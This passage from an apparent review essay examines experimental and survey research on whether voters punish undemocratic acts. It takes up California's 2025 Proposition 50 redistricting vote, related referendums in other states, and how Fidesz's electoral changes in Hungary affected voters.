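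A Danish-language article by Frederiksen, Le Corre Juratic and colleagues (2026), *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* ("Undemocratic behaviour from the real world"), tests more directly how using invented politicians affects responses. They surveyed 17,148 people in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India in two rounds in 2024. In the first round, half the respondents read about something a real leader or party had done, such as Donald Trump's resistance to a peaceful transfer of power or the Hungarian governing party's manipulation of the electoral system. The other half read about similar conduct by an invented future leader of one of their country's two largest parties. Among those who read about an invented leader, 63.7 percent opposed the conduct, compared with 47.5 percent of those who read about a real leader or party.

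The real acts also drew more support when the comparison included only people judging their own party. A party label on an invented politician therefore seems to evoke much weaker loyalty than a real politician does. People already have feelings about Trump or Orbán, and they have often heard the arguments defending his actions and made up their minds.

Earlier experiments probably overstated how many people would oppose such acts in real life, but it is less clear whether they also overstated commitment to democracy. A Republican who defends Trump's conduct after the 2020 election may believe that the election was stolen, in which case the answer reflects a false belief more than indifference to fair elections. Frederiksen and colleagues accept that invented cases are better for isolating the effect of an act, because researchers cannot separate the effect of what Trump did from what people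 already think of him. They recommend real cases for describing how much support actual violations have and for testing ways to reduce it.

In the second round, which left out India, the researchers told some respondents how many fellow citizens had opposed such acts in the first round. This reduced support for the real violations and made people less willing to vote for the politicians responsible, but it had little or no effect on support for the invented violations. Perhaps most people already opposed the invented acts, which left little room for change. Or perhaps people who had heard both sides of a real dispute were unsure whether the act was undemocratic, and the majority's opinion helped them decide. People may thus be more lenient toward real leaders than the earlier experiments suggested, but their opinions may also be easier to change.

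### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a voter rates her own party 80 out of 100 and the other party 20. If a scandal lowers her rating of her own party to 40, she still prefers it and votes the same way. A researcher who counts only votes will record no reaction.

Three preregistered experiments with 8,800 Americans measured these feelings alongside votes. In the first, respondents read plain accounts of ballot fraud and misinformation by a party. The second dealt with gerrymandering, which is subtler and often legal. In the third, respondents read the same story about gerrymandering, attributed to either Fox News, a conservative television channel, or MSNBC, a liberal one.

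In all three, people who learned that their own party had undermined an election felt less attached to it, but most were still unwilling to vote for the other party. The effects were largest for the outright fraud, which also made respondents less hostile towards the other side. The researcher treats these effects as the largest one could expect, since real voters seldom get such unambiguous information. Partisans tended to discount the gerrymandering story when it came from the channel they distrusted, though the difference between the channels was small and the evidence for it was only suggestive.

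These results count against the idea that partisans want to win by any means. It is less clear whether the results should worry a politician. Supporters whose attachment has weakened may give less money, stay at home or back a challenger in the next primary, but these experiments did not follow people long enough to find out. There is some evidence that weakened attachment can last. In a 2023 study of Twitter users, Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen found a large and lasting drop in the number of people who described themselves as Republicans after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Republican voters still nominated Trump again in 2024.

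Feelings are probably the better measure of commitment to democracy, because they can reflect an objection too weak to change a vote. But they are a poor guide to whether voters will remove a leader, since a party can survive a good deal of disappointment among people who still vote for it.

### Traits that respondents fill in for themselves

Random assignment balances the candidate traits that respondents see but not the ones they infer. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mayoral elections, in which many American ballots do not show the candidates' parties. If respondents see only that a candidate is Black, many will assume that the candidate is a Democrat, so an apparent effect of race may be an effect of party.

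Showing the candidate's party as well would stop respondents from inferring it from race, but this has drawbacks. Real voters in such elections do infer party from race, so an experiment that prevents this no longer reflects the choice they face. The measured effect of a trait also tends to shrink as researchers add more traits to the profiles. Aklin and colleagues propose asking a separate group of respondents to guess the missing trait, then using those guesses to estimate how much of another trait's effect comes from assumptions about the missing one. In their test, much of the effect of a candidate's race came from assumptions about party, while political experience made candidates more attractive mostly in its own right.

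Experiments on undemocratic acts usually show the candidate's party and some policies, so respondents don't have to guess these from the act. But they may still infer other traits. In the American experiment on foreign threats, respondents thought undemocratic candidates more aggressive and less warm and competent than democratic ones. Candidates who want to prosecute journalists may therefore lose some of their support because they seem like bullies. This matters little for predicting votes, because real voters would draw the same conclusion about a real candidate, but it could make commitment to democracy look stronger than it is.

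A separate problem is that the average effect of a trait combines how many people like or dislike it with how strongly they feel. The following invented electorate has 100 voters, who choose between an undemocratic candidate and a democratic one:

- Forty voters never support an undemocratic candidate.
- Sixty voters slightly prefer the undemocratic candidate but care more about taxes. They let the undemocratic act decide their vote only when both candidates have the same tax policy.

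Suppose the candidates have the same tax policy in half of the contests. All sixty voters in the second group then vote for the undemocratic candidate, who wins by 60 votes to 40. In the other half, the sixty vote for whichever candidate has the tax policy they want, and random assignment makes that the undemocratic candidate half the time. Over all the contests, the undemocratic candidate averages 60 × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 45 votes. A researcher would report a punishment of five points, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer undemocratic candidates when the tax policies are the same.

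This extreme case is unlikely for undemocratic acts. Svolik found hardly any group that rewards them, so most people seem to lean against them and differ mainly in how strongly. But averages still hide that difference. A ten-point punishment could come from a tenth of voters who would always defect, or from a much larger number who defect only when they have little to lose. In a polarized election, only the first group would still defect. Estimates for individual respondents, such as those of Wunsch and colleagues in Poland, partly avoid this problem, though each is based on only a handful of choices.

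### Asking people directly

Given these difficulties, researchers could go back to asking people what they think. The usual objection is that people will give the respectable answer. Kaftan (2024), in *Lip service to liberal democracy in Western Europe?*, tested this objection with 14,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, using a list experiment, which lets respondents hide their answer.

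One group said directly whether they agreed that it would be better if their country were not a democracy. A second group saw three other statements and reported only how many they agreed with. A third group did the same with a list that also included the statement about democracy. Nobody could tell from a person's number whether that person had agreed with the sensitive statement. But if the third group's average was 0.1 higher than the second group's, about 10 percent must have agreed with it.

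| Country | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Britain | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| France | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Italy | 19.5% | 20.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. List experiments are imprecise, so a bias of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but evidently too few people secretly reject democracy to explain why so many voters tolerate undemocratic leaders. In Italy, one respondent in five openly rejected democracy. The survey was also online, where people feel less pressure than in front of an interviewer.

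Careless answers can distort the results in the opposite direction, making the public look less democratic than it is. If nobody in a sample rejects democracy but one person in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, five percent will appear to reject it. This matters most for rare opinions, and five points would be more than half of the German figure in the table. In a candidate-choice experiment, the same rate of random answers pulls every candidate's support towards 50 percent, so a true loss of 12 points would show up as 10.8.

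Even with that possible exaggeration, few people in most surveys reject democracy outright. Holliday and co-authors concluded in 2024 that antidemocratic attitudes were uncommon in the American public. These findings are compatible with the candidate-choice experiments, since Graham and Svolik assume in their model that every voter dislikes undemocratic acts. But they are evidence against attributing backsliding to a large bloc of voters who want to end democracy.

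What people mean by democracy is a bigger problem than whether they sincerely support it. When Kaftan asked respondents to describe democracy in their own words, its supporters mentioned voting, having a say and freedom of speech. They rarely mentioned checks and balances, minority rights or the rule of law, which elected leaders usually attack first. *Supporting democracy while tolerating autocracy* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) finds little evidence that Europeans are abandoning democracy, but many who support it are also open to authoritarian forms of government. Differences in these attitudes were most consistently related to education.

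General questions about democracy should therefore predict votes poorly, and Svolik's earlier work suggested that they predict whether voters will punish undemocratic politicians about as well as a coin toss. Questions about particular institutions seem to do better, as Wunsch and colleagues found in Poland. A study published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in September 2026 also supports this. According to Dolan's (2026) report for the news site PsyPost, *Study reveals which values actually stop voters from supporting antidemocratic politicians*, party loyalty strongly influenced people's choices, but personal commitment to the institutions of liberal democracy made them less likely to vote for politicians who threatened democratic rules. Survey answers are therefore informative, provided the question names something that a politician might take away.

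### Choosing a society instead of a candidate

People might tolerate an undemocratic candidate and still refuse to live without democracy. They may think one politician will do little damage, or that the courts will stop the worst of it. Several research teams have therefore replaced the two invented candidates with two invented countries and asked people where they would rather live.

In a study published in 2023, Adserà, Arenas and Boix estimated that people in Brazil, France and the United States would choose a country without free elections only if their own income at least tripled. This suggests a far stronger attachment to democracy than the candidate-choice experiments do, but the estimate concerns only elections.

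In *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) separated elections from two other parts of democracy: civil liberties and limits on the leader's power. In 2023, about 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States each saw three pairs of countries and chose which country in each pair they would prefer to be born and grow up in. The countries differed in seven other ways, including safety, corruption, health care and how rich the respondent would be compared with other people there.

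Elections and safety mattered most. Respondents were 14 to 21 points less likely to choose a country without free and fair elections, depending on what replaced them, and 21 points less likely to choose a very dangerous country than a very safe one. Repression of civil liberties lowered a country's chance of being chosen by 12 points, and a leader who could almost always bypass the legislature and the courts lowered it by only 7.

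The researchers then compared countries that had one advantage but lacked another. In the table, a positive number means respondents preferred the country without the democratic feature. "Safety" means a very safe country instead of a very dangerous one, and "wealth" means being richer than most people instead of poorer than most.

| Feature given up | In return for safety | In return for wealth |
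|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | +5 | −4 |
| Civil liberties | +9 | −1 |
| Limits on the leader | +15 | +4 |

Respondents would give up limits on the leader for wealth, but not elections. The figure of −1 is too close to zero to show a preference either way. Safety could outweigh all three features, but only when the alternative was alarming. Respondents still preferred a "somewhat dangerous" country with free elections to the safest country without them. Those who had said beforehand that democracy was very important to them were less willing than others to trade it for wealth, but about as willing to trade it for safety.

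A 2024 experiment with about 12,900 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden estimated how much extra income would offset the loss of each democratic principle. Respondents rated invented countries that differed in their elections, five liberal principles (such as media freedom and obedience to court rulings) and the monthly income the respondent would earn. The researchers divided how much losing a principle lowered a country's rating by how much extra income raised it. For example, if losing free elections lowered the rating by one point and an extra average income raised it by one point, a 100 percent rise in income would offset the loss of free elections.

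The rise in income for which people would have given up free elections ranged from 60 percent in Portugal to 197 percent in Sweden. Only the Swedish figure came close to the tripling of income, a 200 percent rise, estimated by Adserà, Arenas and Boix. People would have given up liberal principles for much less. Israelis would have given up parliamentary oversight of the government for a 13 percent rise and Spaniards for 43 percent. In most of the countries, a rise of about 35 percent would have been enough for people to give up principles such as the rule of law or freedom of speech.

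In a simulation based on the same data, it took a larger rise to win a majority for abolishing all five liberal principles at once than for abolishing free elections alone. The researchers conclude that leaders do better by dismantling such principles one at a time. The simulation seems to me weaker support for this than it appears, because people will naturally want more in return for giving up five things they value than for giving up any one of them. A leader who removes the principles separately still has to compensate people for each. Going slowly helps the leader only if people judge each step on its own and forget the earlier ones, and Yeung's respondents, who could see all the governor's acts within a few minutes, did not seem to forget.

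In the largest of these experiments, researchers recruited 35,281 people through Facebook and Instagram in 32 countries, half of them autocracies. People were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a country if it had free and fair elections, and 15 points more likely if it had a prosperous economy. Free speech mattered slightly less than the economy, and limits on the executive mattered much less. Respondents in the oldest democracies (Australia, Britain and the United States) cared more about the democratic features than people elsewhere did. Respondents who had agreed beforehand that democracy is the best form of government also gave more weight to elections, which is further evidence that direct questions measure some commitment to democracy.

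Participants in this experiment also rated how democratic each country was. Elections and free speech raised that rating considerably more than limits on the executive did. Many people may therefore accept an unchecked leader without feeling they have given up much democracy. Kaftan's open-ended answers also suggest this.

The experiments produced different results on safety. Crime had no significant effect in the 32 countries, whereas danger was the only thing that persuaded Chu and colleagues' respondents to give up elections. The wording may explain the difference, because Chu and colleagues described countries as "safe" or "dangerous" on a four-step scale, which sounds more personal than a high or low level of crime. It may also matter that the 32-country sample included many places where people are used to crime. Together, the results suggest only that an acute sense of danger can weaken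 support for elections.

### Whether the two kinds of experiment conflict

Chu and colleagues suggest that people accept violations by individual candidates because they do not expect the violations to endanger the whole system. Another explanation is that elected leaders mostly attack the parts of democracy that people value least, such as parliamentary oversight, and leave elections in place. Both are plausible, but the second cannot fully explain this acceptance. Graham and Svolik's candidates also proposed redrawing districts and closing polling stations, which directly affect elections, and respondents punished gerrymandering less than they punished ignoring the courts.

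The descriptions of the countries probably explain part of the difference. Respondents were told whether a country had "free and fair elections", so they did not have to judge the elections themselves. Real voters do, and research finds that their judgments are only moderately accurate at best and are influenced by whether their own party won. In another recent experiment, people did not seem especially alert to threats to elections. Dollbaum (2026), in *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?*, reports that 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy disapproved more of violations of the norms of public debate than of threats to the core institutions of electoral democracy. People with populist attitudes were more tolerant of the threats to elections. Someone can value elections highly and still fail to react when a politician starts to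 undermine them.

The invented countries also have no parties. Respondents could trade elections for money, health care or safety, but not for permanent victory over opponents they fear. Their refusal to give up elections for a higher income is good evidence that most people want to live in a democracy, but not evidence of whether they would manipulate an electoral rule to keep the other party out of power. Referendums on electoral rules come closer to testing that, because real voters decide on the rule itself and know which party will gain seats.

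## California's 2025 vote for partisan district maps

A party gerrymanders by packing many opposing voters into a few districts, which their side wins by huge margins, and spreading the rest across districts where it narrowly loses. In November 2025, Californians voted on whether to replace their independent commission's map with one that favoured the Democrats. They were deciding on a real electoral rule, and they knew which party it would help.

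### How the measure reached the ballot

States normally redraw their districts for the US House of Representatives once a decade, after the census. In 2025, President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw theirs early and give the party a chance at five more seats, according to the Associated Press's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). California's Democratic leaders wanted to gain five seats in return, but voters had given control of the state's map to a citizens' commission in 2010. The legislature therefore had to ask voters to approve its own map through a constitutional amendment, Proposition 50.

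The amendment was temporary. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* said that the legislature's map would apply through 2030, covering three House elections, and that the commission would resume drawing maps in 2031. The measure also made it state policy to support independent commissions nationwide, so a yes vote endorsed neutral maps across the country while suspending California's own.

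Proposition 50 passed by 64.4 percent to 35.6 (7,453,339 votes to 4,116,998), according to the California Secretary of State's *Ballot Measure Summary* (2025). Support ranged from 85 percent in San Francisco to 20 percent in rural Lassen County. *Key Takeaways from the Proposition 50 Election*, from the nonpartisan Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), cites an exit poll in which 96 percent of Democrats said they had voted yes. Independents favoured the measure by 57 percent to 43, according to PPIC's *Who Turned Out to Vote on California's Proposition 50*. In an October survey described in PPIC's *Majority of California Voters Support Proposition 50* (2025), 89 percent of Republicans planned to vote no.

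### Liking the commission and suspending its map

In the October survey, 72 percent of likely voters still said that giving the commission the job of drawing district maps had been mostly a good thing. PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2025) reports that this view was more common among people who planned to vote yes (77 percent) than among those who planned to vote no (67 percent).

In the exit poll, 92 percent of voters wanted an independent commission to draw districts, and 63 percent of those voters had voted to suspend their own commission's map. Voters who did both therefore made up about 58 percent of the electorate and about nine in ten yes voters.

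These voters did not quite contradict themselves, because the measure kept the commission and only paused its work. A survey of 4,490 California voters for the Associated Press asked more directly about retaliation. Two thirds opposed states redrawing their districts in response to what other states had done, which is what Proposition 50 did (Newsday, 2025). Only 36 percent of the electorate voted no. Even if all of them opposed such retaliation, about 31 percent of the electorate must have opposed it and voted yes anyway, which is nearly half of the yes side.

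These figures fit Svolik's remark about people who hate gerrymandering but accept it from their own party. They also suggest that most yes voters knew they were supporting gerrymandering, so bias in how they saw their own side's acts explains little here. In OPB's *Democratic voters say California's Prop 50 gives them a way* (2025), for example, Los Angeles voter Adelaide Stone Van Gessel said she disagreed with partisan gerrymandering but had voted yes.

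The Republican vote is weak evidence about principle, because a Republican who voted no was protecting both the commission and the party's seats. Only Democrats had to choose between the two, and about 4 percent of them voted no. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, about 13 percent of partisans abandoned their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position. The comparison is loose, since many of those respondents also had policy reasons to waver. Still, it gives no sign that people become stricter when the choice is real.

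Politically active people also tended to prefer whatever suited their party. The Washington Examiner's *California voters reject overturning independent redistricting commission* reports a summer 2025 poll that included 512 "policy influencers". Among these influencers, 91 percent of Republicans wanted to keep the commission, while 51 percent of Democrats wanted to give its power to the legislature.

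### Partisan gain or a fair national balance

The vote can be read as Democrats giving up a principle for seats. About seven in ten California voters said party control of Congress was very important to them, and these voters overwhelmingly supported the measure. It can also be read as Democrats defending fair representation nationwide. If Texas tilts its map and California does not, the House leans further towards the Republicans than the national vote justifies, even if California's own districts are fair.

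About eight in ten Yes voters said the measure was necessary to counter Republican changes in other states, and only about two in ten said they supported it because it was the best way to draw districts, according to OPB's *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025). But the official ballot title described the measure as a response to "Texas' partisan redistricting", which gave every voter an acceptable reason to cite for supporting it.

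If Texas had not redrawn its map, voters with one motive would be expected to behave differently from voters with the other. The table shows the combined effect on the House if each new map shifted five seats, as its supporters hoped.

| | Texas keeps its old map | Texas redraws |
|---|---|---|
| California votes no | No change | Republicans gain 5 |
| California votes yes | Democrats gain 5 | No change |

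A yes vote gives the Democrats five seats whether or not Texas redraws its map. Someone who cares only about seats, or who thinks five seats outweigh the damage to neutral maps, should therefore vote yes in both cases, but someone who wants a balanced House should vote yes only if Texas redraws.

The vote in the first column never took place, but the evidence suggests that it would have gone differently. Voters of both parties liked the commission, and PPIC thought a measure to abolish it permanently might have been much harder to pass. Even so, if voters changed their minds after Texas acted, that would not prove they cared about balance. The Democrats needed to flip only three seats to win the House, so Texas's five could have decided who controlled it, and that alone might lead a partisan to accept a gerrymander they would otherwise reject.

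Defenders of the measure can also point out that California adopted it openly, for a limited time and by popular vote. Openness made it easier to judge, and the time limit makes it easier to reverse than most backsliding. But the map stays in place until a fixed date, even if Texas restores its old one. The popular vote is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the consent came mainly from the side that stood to gain. Democrats and Democratic-leaning voters are a majority in California, so the Republicans whose representation the map reduced could not have stopped it.

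Retaliation can restore the balance between the parties in the House, but it does not compensate individual voters. A Republican in northern California who loses a representative gains nothing when a Democrat in Houston loses one too. Retaliation can also increase the number of people who live in districts drawn against them. Whether Californians defended fair representation therefore depends partly on whether fairness is owed to parties or to voters.

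The polls suggest that most yes voters cared about neutral maps but were unwilling to keep them while the other party was drawing partisan ones.

### Votes in other states

By the time California voted, Trump had also persuaded Republicans in Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio to draw new maps. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama redrew theirs after the vote. They might have done so even if California had not retaliated, because a Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 weakened protections for majority-Black districts and gave southern states their own reason to redraw. In June, Republicans thought their eight new maps could win them up to 16 more seats, while Democrats hoped for six from California and Utah, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Republicans win the redistricting fight, now its up to voters to decide* (2026). Utah's new map followed a court ruling. Republicans in Kansas and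 Democrats in Illinois refused to redraw theirs.

Most of these maps came from legislatures or courts, but voters in Virginia and Missouri also had a direct say.

| Referendum | Seats at stake | Vote for the partisan map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2025 | 5 for Democrats | 64.4% | In force through 2030 |
| Virginia, April 2026 | 4 for Democrats | 51.7% | Struck down by the state's supreme court |
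| Missouri, November 2026 | 1 for Republicans | 38% | Blocked by voters |

The Virginia Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had broken procedural rules when it put the amendment on the ballot (Ballotpedia, *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum*, 2026). The referendum was much closer than California's, but Virginia is also much less Democratic.

Missouri provides the best evidence that voters will turn down a partisan gain. Its Republican legislators had split up Kansas City to take a seat from a Democrat, Emanuel Cleaver. Opponents collected hundreds of thousands of signatures to force a referendum, and 62 percent of voters blocked the map (Nichanian 2026, *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander*). Trump won Missouri easily in 2024, so many people who had voted for him probably rejected his party's map. Voters blocked it even though Missouri Republicans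 could by then have cited California's map as a justification.

They had little to lose, though, because only one seat was at stake and Missouri's supreme court had already kept the new map out of the 2026 election. Some voters presumably cared more about keeping Kansas City in one district than about gerrymandering, and Democratic-aligned groups had put a lot of time and money into the campaign. In Graham and Svolik's model, even a modest dislike of an undemocratic act is enough to change a vote in a contest like this.

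Indiana's Republican voters punished politicians for refusing to gerrymander. The state senate voted down a new map in December 2025. In the primaries the following May, six Trump-endorsed challengers defeated sitting Republican senators, according to Governing's *Trump-Backed Wins Remake Indiana's Political Landscape* (2026). IPM Newsroom's *Trump-backed candidates win majority of Republican primary races for Indiana Senate* reports that the president's allies spent at least $8.3 million on these races. Some voters may have been acting out of loyalty to Trump, with little thought about maps. Either way, the threat of losing supporters, which is supposed to keep politicians within the rules, pressured these senators to gerrymander.

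Voters elsewhere could respond only by choosing candidates. Republicans lost the House in November 2026, though Rakich's analysis, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026), suggests the new maps still won them several seats.

### Expecting the other side to break the rules first

A voter who believes that the other party will soon rig elections may see rule-breaking by their own party as self-defence. If both sides reason this way, they can weaken a democracy that both would rather keep. Alia Braley and colleagues surveyed 1,973 Americans for *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023) and found that partisans were willing to subvert democratic norms to the extent that they believed the other party's supporters would do the same.

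That correlation could arise because people who would break rules assume that everyone else would too. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. This made the partisans more committed to those norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

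In *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) found an effect of about the same size. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.19 among people who received a correction and 0.25 among those who did not.

Dias and co-authors (2024) concluded that correcting people's misperceptions of their political opponents is not an effective way to address democratic problems. In Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, these misperceptions explained little of people's support for undemocratic practices, and results varied by practice. Corrections do seem to change survey answers immediately, since a second team has reproduced that effect, but the effect may not extend to other countries or to what people do in an election months later.

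Correcting beliefs would have helped even less in California, because Democrats there were reacting to something Republican politicians had actually done in Texas. Braley and colleagues corrected beliefs about ordinary partisans. The Missouri vote suggests that ordinary Republicans may well dislike gerrymandering, but learning this would not have given Democrats back any seats in Texas. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, the 2024 study by Holliday and co-authors, makes the related point that politicians can weaken democracy without the public's support.

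Real violations of democratic principles can also create false beliefs about the other side's voters. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that partisans may infer what those voters want from conspicuous acts, such as the storming of the Capitol, or from how the other side's politicians behave. A Democrat who correctly believes that Texas's legislators violated democratic principles could therefore become too pessimistic about the state's Republican voters.

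### Whether a democratic justification wins support

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, campaigned for Proposition 50 as a defence of democracy. Leaders who weaken democracy often make the same argument. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) tested whether it works with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland.

In the American experiment, just before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 people read an invented news article about a new state law. The law let the secretary of state, who oversees elections, appoint special commissioners in any county suspected of fraud and order new elections. The researchers randomly varied which party had passed the law. They also varied whether that party's spokesperson declined to comment, said the party's majority gave it a mandate, or said the law would stop the other party from committing fraud. In every version,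 opponents and a nonpartisan organisation criticised the law.

On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the respondent's own party had passed the law. The appeal to a mandate changed support by 0.004 and the warning about the other party by 0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. Only 59 percent of respondents could say afterwards which justification the article had given, so many had not taken in the argument.

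The 2,000 respondents in the Polish experiment read about a party's plan to take control of public broadcasting. To make the party's argument harder to miss, Bor and Mazepus had anyone who misremembered the party or its justification read the article again. Support for the plan was 0.20 higher when it came from the respondent's favourite party than when it came from the one they liked least. The warning about the other party added 0.04 overall and 0.08 among supporters of the party behind the plan. The justifications did not sway people who disliked that party.

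California's vote does not contradict these results. Every voter there could hear the same justification, so nobody knows how Californians would have voted on the same map without it. Party loyalty alone could have produced much of the Democratic vote. Support among Democrats rose from 84 percent in the October survey to 96 percent in the exit poll, which might reflect the campaign or differences between the two polls.

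The justification was also stronger in California than in the experiments. Respondents in the experiments read a party's unsupported claim that its opponents were planning fraud, alongside critics' objections to the law. Californians could check that Texas had redrawn its map, and they heard about it for months. A real violation may well persuade more people than an accusation does. If so, a party that breaks the rules gives its opponents a more persuasive excuse to break them too, though the Polish results suggest that the excuse will mostly persuade the opponents' existing supporters.

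## Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's right-wing party, Fidesz, rewrote Hungary's constitution and electoral law after winning the 2010 election. Voters re-elected it in 2014, 2018 and 2022, before a new party, Tisza, defeated it in April 2026. While voters in California and Missouri decided on one electoral rule at a time, Hungarians could judge these rules only by voting for or against the whole government, including its policies on pensions, taxes and immigration.

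### What Fidesz changed

Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and, under the electoral law of the time, 68 percent of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, which takes two thirds of parliament. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele counts twelve amendments in Orbán's first year (*How Viktor Orbán Wins*, 2022). One removed a rule that four fifths of parliament must agree to a new constitution. Fidesz then drafted one behind closed doors and passed it on a party-line vote after nine days of debate.

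The Constitutional Court had been the main check on Hungarian governments. Fidesz gave its own appointees control over nominations to the court and stopped the court from reviewing constitutional amendments. It also tried to impose a retirement age that would have removed older, more left-leaning judges, but softened the plan after the European Union objected. When the court rejected a law, Fidesz simply wrote that law into the constitution, according to Ahlquist, Ichino and colleagues (2015), in *Slouching towards Authoritarianism?*

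The government weakened critical media mainly through money. It withdrew their state advertising and created a Fidesz-controlled media council that could impose ruinous fines. Orbán's friends bought many of the struggling outlets. After the 2018 election, loyal owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

The new electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, of which 106 go to constituency winners and 93 to party lists. Fidesz drew the new constituencies itself. The smallest, with about 60,000 voters, were in Fidesz areas, and the largest, with about 90,000, were in left-wing areas. Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition voters unite behind the strongest challenger. It gave ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries citizenship and the right to vote for party lists, and in 2014, 95 percent of their votes went to Fidesz.

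A less visible change concerned "lost" votes. Suppose candidate X beats candidate Y by 400 votes to 200. Under the old law, Y's 200 votes counted towards Y's party list, which partly made up for the defeat. Under the new law they still do, but X's party list also receives 199 votes, because X needed only 201 to win, and this almost cancels the compensation for Y's party. Scheppele estimates that the rule gave Fidesz five or six extra seats at each of the next three elections.

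### How votes became two-thirds majorities

The table shows the largest party's share of the list vote and of the seats.

| Election | Largest party | Votes | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Socialists | 33% | 54% |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

In both 2014 and 2018, Fidesz won exactly the number of seats it needed to amend the constitution, with less than half of the vote. Without the extra list votes for constituency winners, it would have had only an ordinary majority. New Eastern Europe's *Hungary* (2014) reports that the party's vote within Hungary fell from 2.7 million in 2010 to 2.15 million in 2014, the first election after it changed the electoral rules. Fidesz therefore kept its power to amend the constitution despite losing a fifth of its domestic votes.

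But the old law had also greatly favoured the largest party, as the 1994 result shows. The new rules mattered most while the opposition was divided, because a Fidesz candidate could then win a constituency with well under half the vote. The rules cannot explain why Fidesz was the most popular party. In 2022 six opposition parties ran together, and Fidesz still beat them by 20 points in the list vote.

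Scheppele concluded after that election that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the electoral rules. He still controlled them in 2026 but lost, and the same rules gave Tisza a larger share of the seats than Fidesz had ever won. The rules had protected Orbán only while no rival was more popular than Fidesz.

### What voters thought of the new rules

Most voters seem to have heard about the changes to the electoral system. Ahlquist and his co-authors surveyed 3,000 Hungarians just before the 2014 election and 1,500 of them again a few weeks afterwards. In the 2015 draft of their study, 89 percent of respondents had heard of the changes. The share among all voters was probably lower, since the respondents were unusually interested in politics. When interviewed after the election, 88 percent said they had voted, while official turnout was 62 percent.

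The researchers randomly gave some respondents a short description of the changes, which mentioned the smaller parliament, the new constituencies and the votes for Hungarians abroad. A second group read the same description and also read that Fidesz had made these changes and that the opposition had rejected some of them. A third group read nothing. Respondents then rated how the changes affected the fairness and legitimacy of elections, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

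The description alone had no significant effect. Adding the parties' positions lowered the average rating by 0.17 points, and only people who did not support Fidesz reacted. Fidesz supporters rated the changes 1.68 points higher than everyone else did, about ten times the effect of adding the parties' positions. Ahlquist, Ichino and colleagues (2018) conclude in *How do voters perceive changes to the rules of the game?* that party loyalty shapes how people see even the basic rules of politics.

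The first description was a weak test of the effect of information, because it didn't explain how the changes helped Fidesz, and many Hungarians welcomed a smaller parliament. The description after the election was more pointed, telling respondents that Fidesz had won 67 percent of the seats with 44 percent of the domestic vote, whereas in 2010 it had needed 53 percent for a similar result. On its own, this description made no significant difference either.

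Many Fidesz voters therefore knew that their party had changed the rules and did not call the result unfair. Some may have sincerely believed it was fair. Others may have defended their party when an interviewer asked, without caring how it stayed in power. The survey cannot separate the two groups, though Fidesz voters described the quality of democracy as less important to their vote than other voters did.

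### Why people who disliked such changes kept Fidesz in office

Hungarians objected to attacks on the courts when researchers described them plainly. *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?* (Wunsch and Gessler, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment run around the new year of 2022, three months before Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote. The researchers showed 1,829 people ten pairs of invented leaders, who differed in their views on judges, democracy, economic recovery and Hungarian culture but had no party. The leaders' views on judges had the largest effect. Respondents were 25 percentage points less likely to choose a leader who wanted to remove judges for blocking the government's programme than one who supported judicial independence.

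Wunsch and Gessler expected different groups to tolerate violations for different reasons, such as cash payments for poorer voters and traditional culture for religious ones. They found some signs of this. Poorer respondents were more attracted to leaders who promised direct payments, and they punished leaders who would remove judges about three points less than richer respondents did. Fidesz supporters were 18 to 20 points less likely to choose a leader open to new cultural influences. But every group punished leaders who would remove judges, and the differences between groups seem too small to explain Orbán's victories.

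The missing party labels probably explain more. A Fidesz supporter could, without helping the opposition, reject an anonymous leader who wanted to remove judges. The wording was also much blunter than anything voters heard from Orbán, who did not campaign on removing judges who got in his way. His government proposed a retirement age for judges, and he defended his reforms by pointing to similar arrangements in other countries.

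In the real election, voting against Orbán meant voting for an alliance of five centre and left-wing parties and Jobbik, a formerly far-right party that had moved towards the centre. The alliance received about a million fewer votes than its members had won separately in 2018. Scheppele says that most of Jobbik's former voters went to Fidesz, and concludes that conservatives would not vote for democratic renewal if it might bring back the left. In Graham and Svolik's terms, these voters might have disliked what Orbán had done to the courts, but defecting would have meant giving up too much on policy.

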